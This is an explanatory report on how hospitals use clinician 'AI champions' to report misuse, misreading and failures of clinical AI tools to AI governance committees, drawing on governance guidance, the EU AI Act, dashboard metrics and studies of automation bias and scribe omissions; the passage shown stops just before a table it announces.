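# Clinician AI Champions as a Feedback Channel to Hospital AI Governance Committees

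## What AI champions do and how hospitals oversee AI

An AI champion is a practising clinician whom a hospital names to help colleagues use an AI tool and to report how they use it and where it fails. Because champions still treat patients, they see the tool in use on the ward, in the clinic or in the emergency department. Their reports matter most to the AI governance committee, the hospital body that approves AI tools, oversees their use and can restrict or stop them. The committee works in meetings away from the bedside, so it relies on others to report problems such as a ward using a tool for the wrong patients or nurses reading a low risk score as an all-clear.

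Both the tools and the committees are now common in the United States. More than 80% of physicians use AI in professional settings, according to a statement in the trade magazine 24x7 by Jonathan Perlin, head of the Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals. Perlin named no survey, and "professional settings" may include a doctor occasionally asking a chatbot a question. In a 2025 survey by the software company Censinet and CHIME, an association of hospital IT executives, 84% of US health systems had some form of AI steering committee, but only 10% kept an automated inventory of the AI tools running in their clinical areas, according to the online handbook *Implementing AI in Academic Medicine*. Many committees are probably overseeing tools that they could not quickly list.

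Patients are poorly placed to fill the gap. The Duke-Margolis Institute for Health Policy (2026) pointed out in a white paper on AI safety events that clinical AI is often invisible to patients. People rarely complain about software they don't know is there, so the staff who use it have to fill the gap.

### The tools

Hospital AI comes in a few main kinds, and a clinician meets each one differently:

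- Risk scores and alerts estimate from the patient's record how likely something is, such as sepsis or a sudden decline. The clinician sees a number, a colour or a pop-up warning.
- Image readers search X-rays, scans or retinal photographs for signs of disease. The clinician sees a mark on the image, or a case that has moved up the reading list.
- Note-writing scribes, often sold as "ambient" AI, turn the recorded conversation with a patient into a clinical note. The clinician sees a draft to correct and sign.
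- Message drafters propose a reply to a patient's written question. The clinician sees text already in the reply box, ready to edit, send or delete.
- Record-search assistants answer typed questions about a patient's history. The clinician sees a short answer or summary, sometimes with links to the notes behind it.

Risk scores reached many hospitals well before tools that write text did. In *Governance of Clinical AI applications to facilitate safe and equitable deployment* (2022), Liao, Adelaine and colleagues described nine applications at UW Health, the University of Wisconsin's health system, none of which wrote text for a doctor to sign. Most predicted severe sepsis, deterioration, falls after an emergency visit, opioid misuse or crowding in the emergency department, and one checked chest X-rays for COVID.

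### Who oversees them

Titles differ from one hospital to the next, but the work usually falls to the same few parties.

| Who | Job | What they can do about a problem |
|---|---|---|
| AI governance committee | Approves AI tools and oversees them in use | Restrict a tool, set conditions on it or stop it |
| Deployment team | Puts a tool into use and runs it; includes the clinical and technical owners | Change the workflow, the settings or the training |
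| Clinical owner | Named clinician or manager who answers for how staff use the tool in care | Correct wrong use and rewrite local instructions |
| Technical owner | Named specialist who answers for the software, its data feeds and its link to the patient record | Check logs, repair a feed, adjust a threshold |
| Safety department | Runs the safety reporting system, where staff record harm and near misses (errors that could have harmed a patient but did not) | Investigate an event and report it outside the hospital |
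| Vendor | Company that builds and updates a tool the hospital has bought | Correct or replace the model itself |

UW Health began with a separate workgroup for each AI tool. Each workgroup tested its tool on local patients, checked how it performed for different demographic groups and decided how its output would fit into care. This was quick and suited each case, but nobody had an overview of all the tools. The health system therefore set up one committee to receive every new proposal and kept the workgroups as its sub-committees, which continue to meet after their tools launch. By 2022, the committee and its workgroups had overseen ten deployments, two retirements and one tool that never went live.

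Liao and colleagues, who work in the system they describe, took the retirements as a sign that monitoring was succeeding. That may be right, but they define a retirement as the removal of a tool that worked and was no longer needed. For example, the crowding model was no longer needed after the emergency department raised its daily staffing. Their tally includes no tool that the hospital removed because clinicians had found problems with it, and those are the problems champions are meant to report.

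They acknowledged that the committee does not necessarily oversee AI inside an FDA-approved device that the hospital cannot modify. The committee may also not know about AI that a vendor includes in a larger product without marketing it as an algorithm. Clinicians still use those features, and a champion may well be the first to ask whether anyone has reviewed them.

Other health systems organize AI oversight differently. According to the American Hospital Association's *Avoiding Missteps* (2026), CommonSpirit, with 150 hospitals, has a 25-member committee drawn from technology, clinical care, ethics, mission and finance. The committee has rejected 17 proposed uses of AI. Intermountain Health, with 33 hospitals, added responsibility for AI to the charter of every existing board committee instead of creating a separate one. It also gave cross-functional teams a target of 30 days to approve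 or reject an idea. The right committee for a champion to approach at Intermountain therefore depends on the tool, without the single obvious choice that CommonSpirit offers.

Published advice on who should sit on a committee is fairly uniform. *Advancing healthcare AI governance through a comprehensive maturity model* (Hussein, Zink and colleagues, 2026) reviewed governance frameworks from 2019 to 2024. They usually recommend including data scientists, AI developers, clinicians, ethics and legal experts, and patients or their representatives. More than one framework also called for a system for individuals to report errors, failures and misses. Practice lags behind this advice. The review cites findings that most US hospitals use predictive models, but only two-thirds check them for accuracy and half for bias.

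Daily monitoring tends to fall to staff below the governance committee. In *Get all hands on deck before—and after—implementing health AI*, the American Medical Association (AMA) gives department leads the job of monitoring how clinicians use AI and adjusting features, workflows or training. Data science staff check the outputs for accuracy and fairness. A department lead cannot watch every shift, though, and much of a champion's work is helping the lead with that job.

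### Three meanings of "champion"

The term "champion" is older than hospital AI. In 1963 Donald Schön, who wrote about how organisations change, used it for someone who pushes a new invention through a company despite colleagues' resistance. Implementation researchers, who study how proven practices get into routine use, took up the idea. Hospitals applied it when they replaced paper charts with electronic records, naming "physician champions" and "super users" who learned the system early, helped colleagues through the first weeks and argued for it in their departments. Their purpose was to get colleagues to use the system.

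Much of this has carried over to AI. *The rise of the clinician champion*, in Becker's Hospital Review, describes programmes at four US healthcare organisations, and nearly all the results it reports concern uptake. Corewell Health in Michigan says its champions' demonstrations helped it distribute more than three-quarters of its ambient AI licences and keep 92% of users. At Providence, champions hold office hours, write training for their own specialties and visit hospitals to check on adoption. These are the health systems' own accounts, with no comparison group. The trials discussed later address whether champions change practice at all.

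Champions do find problems with AI tools. AdventHealth in Florida piloted a tool that helps physicians answer patients' questions, and Philip Wu, AdventHealth's chief medical information officer, said early feedback from champions "greatly improved accuracy and tone". But the champions gave that feedback during a pilot, to people preparing a wider launch, and their local leaders had nominated them to coach their peers. The article doesn't describe any champion telling a governance committee that a tool already in general use should be stopped.

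The word "champion" now covers three jobs. An advocate persuades colleagues to use a tool and teaches them how. An accountable owner answers for how staff use the tool in care. Some hospital documents call this person the champion, though "clinical owner" is clearer. A reporter of problems finds misuse, misread outputs and safety concerns in daily care and takes them to people who can change or stop the tool. The rest of this report is about champions who report problems.

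One person often holds more than one of these jobs, especially in a small department. Suppose a hospital physician argued for a sepsis alert, became its clinical owner once the committee approved it, and is now the person nurses go to when it fires too often. She knows the tool better than anyone else at the hospital, but because she argued for it, she also has a motive to believe the nurses will get used to the alerts.

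*Transparency and Training*, from the US nonprofit Institute for Healthcare Improvement (IHI), recommends "AI champions" to support colleagues who are learning a tool. It lists channels for frontline users to report issues separately, further down the same list, without mentioning champions.

### What the Joint Commission and CHAI ask for

In June 2025 the Joint Commission (2025) announced a partnership with the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), a nonprofit that clinicians founded to promote responsible health AI. The two planned guidance, practical playbooks and a certification programme. The guidance appeared that September. Joint Commission and CHAI's *The Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare (RUAIH)* has seven elements:

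1. Policies on AI and a structure to govern it
2. Privacy for patients, and openness with them about AI
3. Secure data, with limits on how others may use it
4. Continuing checks on the quality of tools in use
5. Voluntary, blinded reports of safety events that involve AI
6. A process for finding and reducing risk and bias
7. Training for the staff who use the tools

A hospital should have a formal structure for selecting, implementing and overseeing AI tools, which need not be a separate team. The suggested expertise includes safety and incident reporting as well as clinical operations. The hospital's board should receive regular updates on AI use, outcomes and possible adverse events. "Designated individual(s)" with technology expertise should lead the use of AI across the organisation.

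Hospitals should monitor AI tools according to risk, checking those that inform or drive clinical decisions more often than those that help with paperwork. Hospital policy should identify who monitors the tools and provide for an AI dashboard and a process for reporting adverse events or continuing errors to leadership and vendors. The Joint Commission and CHAI also want hospitals and vendors to share information with each other, so that a software update can prompt an unplanned check and vendors learn of faults that hospital staff find.

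A hospital should treat harm or a near miss involving AI like any other patient safety event and record it in its existing incident system. Examples are an unsafe recommendation, a major drop in performance after an update, and biased output. The hospital can also send a blinded report, with anything that would identify the patient or the hospital removed, to an independent body such as a federally listed Patient Safety Organization. If the tool is a regulated device, the FDA's own reporting routes also apply. The guidance again calls for designated individuals, this time to focus on AI quality and safety.

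Each hospital is left to decide how a nurse's doubt about an alert reaches the incident system, and how to handle complaints that don't involve a safety event, such as one about a score that half the ward finds confusing.

CHAI came closer to addressing these questions on 27 May 2026, when it released governance playbooks in eight domains. CHAI's *AI Governance in Community Health* (2026), a slide summary for community health centres, gives a few first steps for each domain. These include escalation and override paths, an AI incident reporting process and a feedback or concerns channel for AI, but not champions. Christopher Lee, a UCLA Health nurse who worked on the playbooks, spoke in CHAI's *Governance Playbook Spotlight* (2026) of making sure the text explicitly named nurses as people who belong in AI governance. He suggested that users could give feedback on a tool through focus groups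 and advisory councils.

The certification followed in June 2026. It is voluntary and open to any healthcare organisation, with or without Joint Commission accreditation, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Joint Commission launches voluntary AI certification program for healthcare organizations*. It applies to how an organisation manages AI and does not certify products. The standards cover five areas: governance, data management, risk and bias reduction, monitoring and evaluation, and transparency with education and training. Reviewers may check for written policies on permitted and prohibited uses, for example, according to Digital Health Insights' *Joint Commission launches responsible AI use certification* (2026).

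Ken Grubbs, a Joint Commission executive, told Healthcare Dive that he wanted organisations to keep some kind of registry of their AI products and track changes to them, but to choose their own form of governance. William Walders, another executive there, said the team had considered prescribing who sits on the governance body but decided against it because one person may fill several posts in a small hospital: "we didn't want to be as prescriptive as deciding roles and responsibilities". Because the programme leaves the committee's membership open, it is very unlikely to require champions.

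Hackensack Meridian Health (2026), a New Jersey network, announced on 29 July that it was the first health system to earn the certification. The announcement covers the network's governance structure, monitoring of tools and role-specific training, but does not mention champions or how its clinicians raise concerns.

### Hospitals as deployers under the EU AI Act

In the European Union, the law sets these duties. The 2024 AI Act distinguishes between providers and deployers of AI systems. A provider is broadly the company that develops a system and puts it on the market, and a deployer is an organisation that uses the system in its work. Hospitals that use high-risk AI medical devices will probably count mainly as deployers, according to the International Bar Association's *AI based medical devices*. The distinction matters because EU medical device law is aimed mostly at manufacturers. The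 advocacy group Health Action International argued in *Medical AI at Risk* (2026) that this law puts no comparable duties on those who use AI in care.

Article 26 of the Act lists what deployers of high-risk systems must do. Going by the European Commission's *Article 26*, an official summary, and the wording of the article itself, a hospital will have to:

- use the system according to its instructions
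- assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support
- monitor the system in operation and inform the provider and the authorities of risks
- report a serious incident immediately, to the provider first and then to the importer or distributor and the authorities
- keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months
- tell affected workers and their representatives about the system, and tell people when they are subject to AI-assisted decisions

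As of December 2026, none of these duties applies yet. They were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but an amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force six days earlier and postponed them (White & Case, *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*). They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone high-risk systems, which Annex III of the Act lists by use, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already have their own safety law, including medical devices. The timeline in the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025, updated 21 October 2026) gives the same dates.

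For most tools involved in diagnosis, the EU AI Act deadline to plan for is 2028. ICT&health's *The EU AI Omnibus cuts deadlines, but not bureaucracy* includes radiology tools, diagnostic software and critical decision support in this group if they are already regulated as medical devices. The status of AI scribes is less settled. They could pass as low-risk administrative software, but many healthcare providers have put off using them because of the uncertainty. Deployers must already take measures to support AI literacy among the staff who use these systems, as Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) confirmed after the Act was amended.

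The Act does not require champions either. Its closest requirement is for human overseers, and *Article 26* leaves a deployer free to organise its own people and resources for that purpose. A hospital could make its champions the overseers, but this would be a bigger job than reporting problems. An overseer needs the authority to act on what the system produces, while a champion who reports problems needs only to notice them and have a reliable way to reach someone with that authority.

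## Deciding what champions should watch for and what to leave to dashboards

A champion who still sees patients cannot watch everything an AI tool does. Some problems show up only in counts over hundreds of patients, which software can track better than a busy nurse can. Others involve a few patients on one ward and a colleague who misunderstands a score, and these rarely change a hospital-wide figure.

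Besides its champions, a hospital has two ways to look for problems. Dashboard monitoring automatically tracks a tool's inputs, outputs, accuracy and usage, and shows staff aggregate figures. In a chart audit, a reviewer compares a sample of patient records with what the tool produced. Nobody seems to have compared champions, dashboards and audits on the same tool, so any division of labour among them rests on studies of AI tools, reports of device problems and some arithmetic.

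### What a dashboard computes

For a sepsis score that updates every few hours for each adult inpatient, a thorough dashboard would show input drift, calibration, sensitivity, alert volume and acceptance rate.

Input drift is a change in the data going into the tool. Monitoring software sorts a measurement such as age into bands and compares the share of patients in each band now with the share when the hospital tested the tool. One common summary, the population stability index, adds up (a − e) × ln(a/e) over all the bands, where e is the old share and a the new one. If the youngest band falls from 25% of patients to 20%, the oldest rises from 25% to 30%, and the others stay the same, the index is about 0.02. By a common rule of thumb, anything under 0.1 needs no action. The index can stay that low while a ward starts using the tool's score to decide which patients a doctor sees, because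 the mix of patients hasn't changed.

Calibration compares predicted risk with what happened. If the tool scores 1,000 patients at 2% and 20 of them turn out to have sepsis, it is perfectly calibrated at that level. Its calibration stays perfect even if a nurse reads "2%, low risk" as "no sepsis" and stops looking, although she will be wrong about 20 of every 1,000 such patients.

Sensitivity is the share of patients with a condition whom the tool flagged. If it flagged 80 of 100 patients with sepsis, its sensitivity is 80%. Hospitals usually determine who had sepsis from diagnosis codes or test results that arrive later, so undiagnosed cases aren't counted. Sensitivity also doesn't measure whether anyone came to the bedside after the flag.

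Accuracy figures can mislead a committee even when they are correct. IHI's *AI Monitoring* describes a model that predicted which heart failure patients would be readmitted. Its area under the curve (AUC), the chance that it ranks a random patient who was readmitted above one who wasn't, was acceptable. The oversight committee then asked how often the model's high-risk flags were correct and found that fewer than half were. A team that gets ten flags a week and sees one or two readmissions will soon ignore the flags.

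Alert volume is a count, per day or per 100 patients, and it reacts quickly. In one study of US hospitals, sepsis alerts more than doubled in the weeks after the first COVID-19 admissions. But a steady count shows only that the tool is still firing. Nurses may be clearing every alert at the start of a shift to reach the screen underneath. *From model failure to system harm* (Sebin and Karaman Sebin, 2026) cites evidence that clinicians accept fewer alerts as the alerts repeat, and that filtering can spare physicians alerts while moving the work to someone else.

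Their article traces a hazard from a weakness in the data, through the AI's output and the staff's response, to a clinical decision and possibly to harm. Drift, calibration and sensitivity describe the data and the output. Champions are most useful at the next step, where colleagues trust, question or ignore the output, or delay acting on it. The acceptance rate is the only common dashboard figure that covers this step, and it is hard to interpret.

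### What a high acceptance rate can mean

The acceptance rate is the number of outputs that staff accept divided by the number they receive. Let p be the share of outputs that are right, a the share of right outputs that staff accept, and b the share of wrong outputs that they accept. Then:

acceptance rate = p × a + (1 − p) × b

In a hypothetical comparison of two AI tools that draft messages to patients, the better tool gets 95% of drafts right, and staff accept 95% of the right drafts and 10% of the wrong ones. The worse tool gets only 80% right, and staff accept 92% of the right drafts and 86% of the wrong ones. Staff accept about 91% of drafts from each tool, but out of 1,000 drafts, they send patients 5 wrong messages with the better tool and 172 with the worse one.

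Automation bias is accepting a machine's output without enough checking, and it appears in the formula as a high b. A dashboard can't compute b unless someone has first worked out which outputs were wrong.

The best-known estimate for message drafters comes from MedStar Health, a health system in the Baltimore-Washington area. In March 2026 Raj Ratwani, who directs its human factors centre, said that when an AI-drafted message contains an error, 75% of physicians miss it, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Merging AI Risk Management Into Patient Safety Reporting* (2026). He was referring to simulations, and a published one from MedStar and its research partners fits his description. Twenty primary care physicians reviewed and edited 18 AI-drafted replies to patients, as Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* reported. Four drafts contained significant errors:

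- a typo in the name of a medicine
- outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination
- no recognition of urgent signs of a possible blood clot
- a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of diabetes, passed off as a stomach bug

*AI tools help draft patient messages but may introduce critical errors* (epocrates, 2025) reports that 13 to 15 of the 20 physicians, or 65% to 75%, failed to deal adequately with each error. Only five picked up the ketoacidosis, so Ratwani's 75% matches the top of the range. *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses to Patient Portal* (PcMED Project) reports that the average physician missed 66.6% of the faulty drafts, and two-thirds is the fairer figure to quote.

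Between 35% and 45% of the physicians sent the faulty drafts unedited, and an acceptance rate would have counted each of these as a success. Afterwards, 90% said they trusted the drafts. But the study was small, and all the physicians worked from AI drafts, so it can't show how many mistakes they would have made writing replies themselves.

Errors that physicians do notice take up their time instead. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) describes a large study of a patient portal in which errors and unneeded detail in AI drafts could add to physicians' editing. Such problems at least show up in the usage figures.

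Experience only partly protects clinicians from following wrong AI advice. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, inexperienced readers' correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8%, and very experienced readers' from 82.3% to 45.5%. Even very experienced readers would probably follow some wrong advice in a real reading room, but the size of the drop won't carry over, because the suggestions were staged and wrong far more often than a hospital would tolerate.

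In a randomized study that Sebin and Karaman Sebin cite, systematically biased AI lowered the diagnostic accuracy of 457 clinicians by 11.3 percentage points, and visual explanations of the AI's reasoning did not significantly reduce the loss. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, adds that trainees and non-specialists agree with wrong outputs more often, and that people defer more to outputs that are harder to check. A champion short of time could start by watching junior staff and outputs that take several minutes to verify.

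Clinicians can agree with a wrong AI output without being influenced by it. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026), 13 family physicians held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients. They named the right diagnosis among their top three 74.6% of the time with the AI assistant and 62.3% without it. When the assistant was wrong, the physician's first diagnosis matched its suggestion 55.8% of the time if the suggestion was on screen. The match rate was still 38.8% when the physician couldn't see the suggestion, presumably because hard cases can lead doctors and software to the same mistake. Only the gap between those two rates suggests automation bias, and it was not statistically significant. One of the three authors is affiliated with the company that makes the assistant.

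Editing figures for AI scribes are just as ambiguous. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, by Taylor, Jost and colleagues, covers 31 physicians who used a scribe at UC Davis Health for two months in 2024. They changed a median of 9% of the scribe's words, with individual averages ranging from 1.9% to 69.3%, and left 14.9% of the notes unedited. The physician who averaged 1.9% may have had excellent drafts or may have stopped reading them.

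Someone has to check the records to find out which. In a study that Sebin and Karaman Sebin describe, reviewers checked records from 1,469 visits to 16 primary care clinics in Kenya. They found actively harmful recommendations from a language model in 115 visits, and 67 of these recommendations had reached the final documentation, so b is about 58% for the most dangerous outputs. A later trial with 9,691 patients found no significant difference in treatment failure after 14 days and no serious adverse event that the investigators attributed to the tool, so harmful text in a record does not necessarily harm the patient.

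Few researchers publish even basic figures on how often clinicians agree with an AI tool or override it. *AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems in Primary Care* reviewed 11 studies, and none reported these figures.

A champion can't calculate b from conversations but can ask colleagues when they last disagreed with the tool and what they would have done without it. If a doctor has used a sepsis score daily for six months and can't remember ever overruling it, that deserves a closer look, whatever the dashboard shows.

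### What scribes leave out

AI scribes seem to make more omissions than any other kind of error, and omissions are harder for a reader to notice than written errors because nothing on the page shows that something is missing.

In *Accuracy and Safety of AI-Enabled Scribe Technology*, Biro (2025) tested two commercial scribes at MedStar. The researchers turned recordings of 11 real outpatient visits into scripts. Medical residents and researchers read the scripts aloud to the scribes as doctor and patient, and the residents checked the 44 draft notes that resulted. They found 127 errors, an average of 2.9 per note, and 31 of the notes had at least one. Omissions made up 83% of the errors from one product and 54% from the other. Inappropriate additions made up only 4% and 11%, respectively.

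In his March 2026 remarks, Ratwani said there were multiple errors in each encounter and mentioned omissions and additions together. The average in the published study supports him on the number of errors, though 13 of the 44 notes had none. Far more of the errors in the study were omissions than additions.

Biro explains that clinicians find omissions hard to catch because they have to rely on memory. A doctor can recognise a wrong dose when she reads it, but she will notice a missing symptom only if she remembers, perhaps six patients later, that the patient mentioned it.

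The UC Davis physicians reported fewer omissions, finding them in 64 of the 356 notes they rated (18%), although omissions were still their most common error. They judged that 19 notes (5.3%) contained an error that posed a serious or imminent risk if nobody corrected it. One of these notes left out the patient's account of weight loss, fatigue and a change of medicine, and another left out a CT scan that the doctor had discussed. These physicians were volunteers rating their own visits from memory, typically about four hours later, whereas the MedStar residents had just read the conversation aloud from a script. The UC Davis physicians may therefore have forgotten some of the details the scribe omitted.

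Usage figures don't show when an AI scribe leaves something out of a note and nobody adds it. An audit can find these omissions by comparing notes with recordings or transcripts, if the hospital keeps them. Champions can help by learning what scribes tend to leave out of notes in their specialty. In one MedStar note, for example, the scribe failed to record which ear the doctor was describing, which an ear, nose and throat surgeon would know to check but a data analyst might not.

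A quick rating form also helps, up to a point. The UC Davis form took a median of 38 seconds to fill in, but most physicians rated fewer than the 20 notes they had agreed to rate, despite repeated reminders.

### Misuse, misreading and workarounds

Workflow misuse means using a tool for a purpose, patient group or step in care that the hospital has not approved it for. Clinicians can do this without being reckless. The FDA has written to healthcare providers about software that looks for blocked arteries in brain scans, because it had evidence that some providers might not know what the software was for. Staff can also follow only part of an output. In one case reported to the FDA, a clinician gave the insulin that a dosing program recommended but not the carbohydrate that went with it, and the patient's blood sugar then dropped too low.

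Output misunderstanding means drawing a conclusion that the output doesn't support. For example, five people who were having heart attacks got the reading "normal sinus rhythm" from a home heart monitor. That reading means only that the heart is beating in a regular pattern, and the device cannot detect a heart attack. At least one of them put off going to hospital because they took the reading to mean that nothing was wrong. Clinicians can make the same mistake, as when a nurse takes a low sepsis score as proof that there is no infection. Nothing has malfunctioned in either case, so a dashboard would have no fault to record.

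Some misuse involves tools that the hospital doesn't run. Health Tech World's *AI chatbot risks top health tech hazard report* (2026) reports that ECRI, a patient safety organisation, ranked misuse of chatbots as the top health technology hazard of 2026. Clinicians are among those who may use them. A hospital has no dashboard for a chatbot on a doctor's own phone, but a colleague may well know about it.

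Workarounds are the steps staff take to get past a tool that slows them down. Suppose a score won't appear until someone enters a respiratory rate, and nurses on a busy night type 16 for every patient. If enough of them do it, the technical owner will notice an unusual number of 16s in the drift figures. IHI notes that tracking usage can also expose workarounds and differences between care teams. This data won't show why the nurses do it, but a champion who works those nights can probably explain.

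The hardest cases are those in which staff see the harm but don't connect it to the AI. Ratwani called his own hospital system's method for reporting AI problems "a weak solution", because frontline staff may blame a problem on something completely different. Suppose a parent follows an AI-drafted message about a stomach bug, and two days later the child arrives in the emergency department with ketoacidosis. Staff will probably report a delayed diagnosis at the clinic without mentioning the AI. In the Duke-Margolis white paper *AI Safety in Health Systems*, Joyce, Economou and Silcox (2026) warn that staff may under-report or misattribute AI safety events, partly because they don't always know that an AI tool is part of their workflow. AHRQ, the US federal agency for research on healthcare quality, advises training risk managers to recognise how AI can contribute to harm or obscure its source.

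Without a list of the AI tools that affect the ward, including those built into larger products, a champion is as likely as anyone else to overlook them. With the list, she can ask whether one of these tools contributed to an odd event. But she still depends on colleagues to tell her about such events, and those who notice a problem often have reasons to stay silent.

### Use problems and device faults

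Reports to the FDA offer some evidence of how often problems come from how people use a device rather than from the device itself. Researchers classified 266 reports about machine-learning medical devices from 2015 to October 2021.

| Main problem | Reports | Reports with patient harm |
|---|---|---|
| The device or its data | 248 (93%) | 33 (13%) |
| The way people used it | 18 (7%) | 10 (56%) |

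Use problems were rare, but reports of them were about four times as likely to involve harm as reports of device problems (relative risk 4.2, 95% confidence interval 2.5 to 7). Device problems still harmed more patients in total.

Neither figure transfers easily to a hospital ward. One model of mammography machine accounted for 184 of the 266 reports, most of them about mechanical trouble such as moving parts. Manufacturers filed 241 reports, and hospitals and other facilities filed only 11. Companies must report a malfunction that could have hurt someone even if it didn't, but they will rarely hear about a misreading that does no harm. The absence of these harmless cases would make use problems look both rarer and more harmful than they are.

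The labels are unreliable too. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* describes a blood glucose monitor with 275 reports, 231 of them labelled as malfunctions. Many of those 231 described user errors, such as testing with an expired strip.

Newer research on recalls also points to problems with how devices are used. Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, followed 903 devices, of which 43 were recalled. Usage problems were the most common type, reported for 12 of the recalled devices, followed by software faults (11) and wrong outputs (10). After adjustment for other features, devices with reported usage problems had about 3.3 times the hazard of recall, but the 95% credible interval (0.97 to 10.71) just includes 1, which would mean no difference.

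All of this evidence covers a small part of hospital AI. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* found reported adverse events for only 36 devices, 5.2% of those it examined. Joyce and colleagues point out that many documentation tools fall outside the FDA's authority. The device reports are a good reason to have someone watch how colleagues use AI, but they are too limited to show what share of a hospital's AI problems that person will find.

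### A drop in accuracy and a misuse on one ward

For some problems a champion is the wrong instrument. In this invented example, a health system's sepsis score slips from 80% sensitivity to 70%.

One of its units has 10 sepsis cases a month. The unit expects 2 misses a month at 80% sensitivity and 3 at 70%. Its champion would notice nothing, which is reasonable because even a score still at 80% would produce three or more misses in about a third of months. Across the whole system, which has 500 cases a month, the same drop raises expected misses from 100 to 150. The standard deviation of the monthly count at 80% sensitivity is √(500 × 0.2 × 0.8), or about 9, so 150 misses is more than five standard deviations above the expected 100. Chance alone would produce that many less than once in a million months.

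The champion could eventually detect the decline by recording every case for a year and finding 36 misses where she expected 24. By then the score would have missed 600 extra patients across the system. Such gradual decline does happen. Sebin and Karaman Sebin cite a prediction model, used across the US Veterans Health Administration, whose alarms became less reliable over time.

Now suppose the score is back at 80%. The same system scores 20,000 patients a month, and the committee has approved the tool for general adult wards only. Maternity staff have begun to look at it anyway and take a low score as a reason not to call a doctor. This affects 40 patients a month, or 0.2% of the total.

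Suppose two of the 40 have sepsis and the score misses both. If the dashboard counts them, sensitivity falls from 400 of 500 cases (80%) to 400 of 502 (79.7%), while chance alone typically moves it by nearly 2 points from one month to the next. The acceptance rate can't shift by more than about 0.2 points if each patient counts once, and 40 patients won't visibly change the input data or the number of alerts. Staff on the maternity unit, though, encounter one of these patients more than once a day, so a midwife who knows where the committee approved the score for use will notice the problem within a week.

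Once she has reported it, the technical owner can add a count of scores opened in maternity, and the dashboard will show whether the practice stops. The hospital could have included that count from the start only if someone had foreseen the misuse.

### Dividing the work

Many hospitals don't have a dashboard like the one in these examples. According to IHI, most organisations rely on manual audits and periodic reviews, and no ready-made product yet tracks performance continuously and by patient group. Methods for monitoring tools that write text are even less settled, and structured review by clinicians is one early approach.

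Champions at a hospital in this position may be able to catch misuse and misreading, but each sees too few cases to detect a slow loss of accuracy. To detect that, somebody has to pool the cases from every unit at regular intervals, even if only in a spreadsheet.

The division in the table is a reasonable starting point. It is a judgement based on the evidence and arithmetic above, and no hospital has tested it as a whole.

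| Problem | Who or what should look for it | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Slow loss of accuracy across the hospital | Dashboard, or a regular audit of pooled cases | One unit has too few cases to tell decline from chance |
| Broken data feed or sudden jump in alerts | Dashboard and champion | Counts change quickly, and staff notice odd scores |
| Lower accuracy for one patient group | Dashboard by group, with chart audit | Small groups need pooled data and a check of the diagnoses |
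| Use for the wrong patients, purpose or step in care | Champion first, then a dashboard count | Few patients, but plain to colleagues on the ward |
| Misread scores or results | Champion | The output is correct, so no accuracy figure changes |
| Workarounds | Champion and dashboard | Usage data can show the pattern, and colleagues can explain it |
| Wrong outputs that staff accept | Chart audit and champion | Someone must first establish which outputs were wrong |
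| Omissions from notes and messages | Chart audit and champion | Reviewers need the original conversation or message, and specialists know what tends to go missing |
| Harm that staff don't connect with AI | Chart audit by the safety department, with a champion | Reviewers need to know which tools were in use at the time |

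## Choosing champions and giving them time and training

Somebody on the unit is usually the one who notices misread scores, workarounds and use on the wrong patients. A hospital has to decide which clinicians should look out for these problems, how many it needs and how much of their week to set aside. Research on clinical champions helps with some of these choices, though most of it concerns people whose job was to get a new practice adopted.

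### What champion studies have measured

In *The effectiveness of champions in implementing innovations in health care*, Santos, Graham and colleagues (2022) reviewed 35 quantitative studies on subjects from vaccination to electronic records. Only one was a randomised trial, and 23 were cross-sectional surveys, which can't show whether champions raised uptake or keen hospitals were more likely to have them. In 25 of the studies, the researchers recorded little more than whether respondents thought their workplace had a champion.

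Five of the seven studies that looked at whole organisations linked champions with greater uptake. Results for individual clinicians were mixed, and the evidence was too thin or inconsistent to show whether patients did better. In one study, cystic fibrosis centres with a champion were less likely to apply a guideline on parents' smoking. Santos and colleagues also summarise a 2018 review by Miech and colleagues, which found 11 quantitative studies among 199 publications and concluded that champions generally help adoption, despite some mixed results. In *Ensuring Success*, Carpenter, Magid and colleagues (2025) began their project at the US Department of Veterans Affairs from the premise that having a champion does not ensure success.

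The 35 studies measured things like vaccination rates, referrals and use of electronic records, and in a few cases infections or deaths. None counted the problems that champions found, so a hospital can't use them to predict whether a champion who persuades a whole ward to use an AI scribe will also notice what the scribe leaves out.

The closest evidence on finding problems comes from surgery. In *Effect of monitoring surgical outcomes using control charts*, Duclos, Chollet and colleagues (2020) randomised 40 French surgical departments to carry on as usual or to review their own results every quarter. Each of the 20 reviewing departments had two champions, a surgeon and a colleague (another surgeon, an anaesthetist or a nurse). The researchers gave them charts of deaths, intensive care stays, reoperations and severe complications, with limits that separated chance variation from changes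 worth investigating. The champions led team meetings about the charts, kept a log of changes to care and drew up improvement plans.

Major adverse events fell by 0.9 percentage points more in these departments than in the others (95% confidence interval 0.4 to 1.4), or one event prevented for every 114 patients. Improvement was greatest in departments that followed the programme closely. But the trial tested charts, posters, meetings and champions as a package, so it can't show how much the champions contributed. The champions also worked from figures someone else had calculated, whereas an AI champion often has to spot a problem before anyone has measured it.

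### Which profession

Colleagues seem to value a champion from their own profession. *The role of champions in the implementation of technology in healthcare services* (Pettersen, Eide and Berg, 2024) reviews 23 studies of new technology. One, a survey of Australian allied health staff, found that such a champion was the most important help when hospitals introduced electronic records.

Who reads the AI's output and who sees what happens next probably matter more for finding problems. No study has compared professions in this role, so the table is based on judgement.

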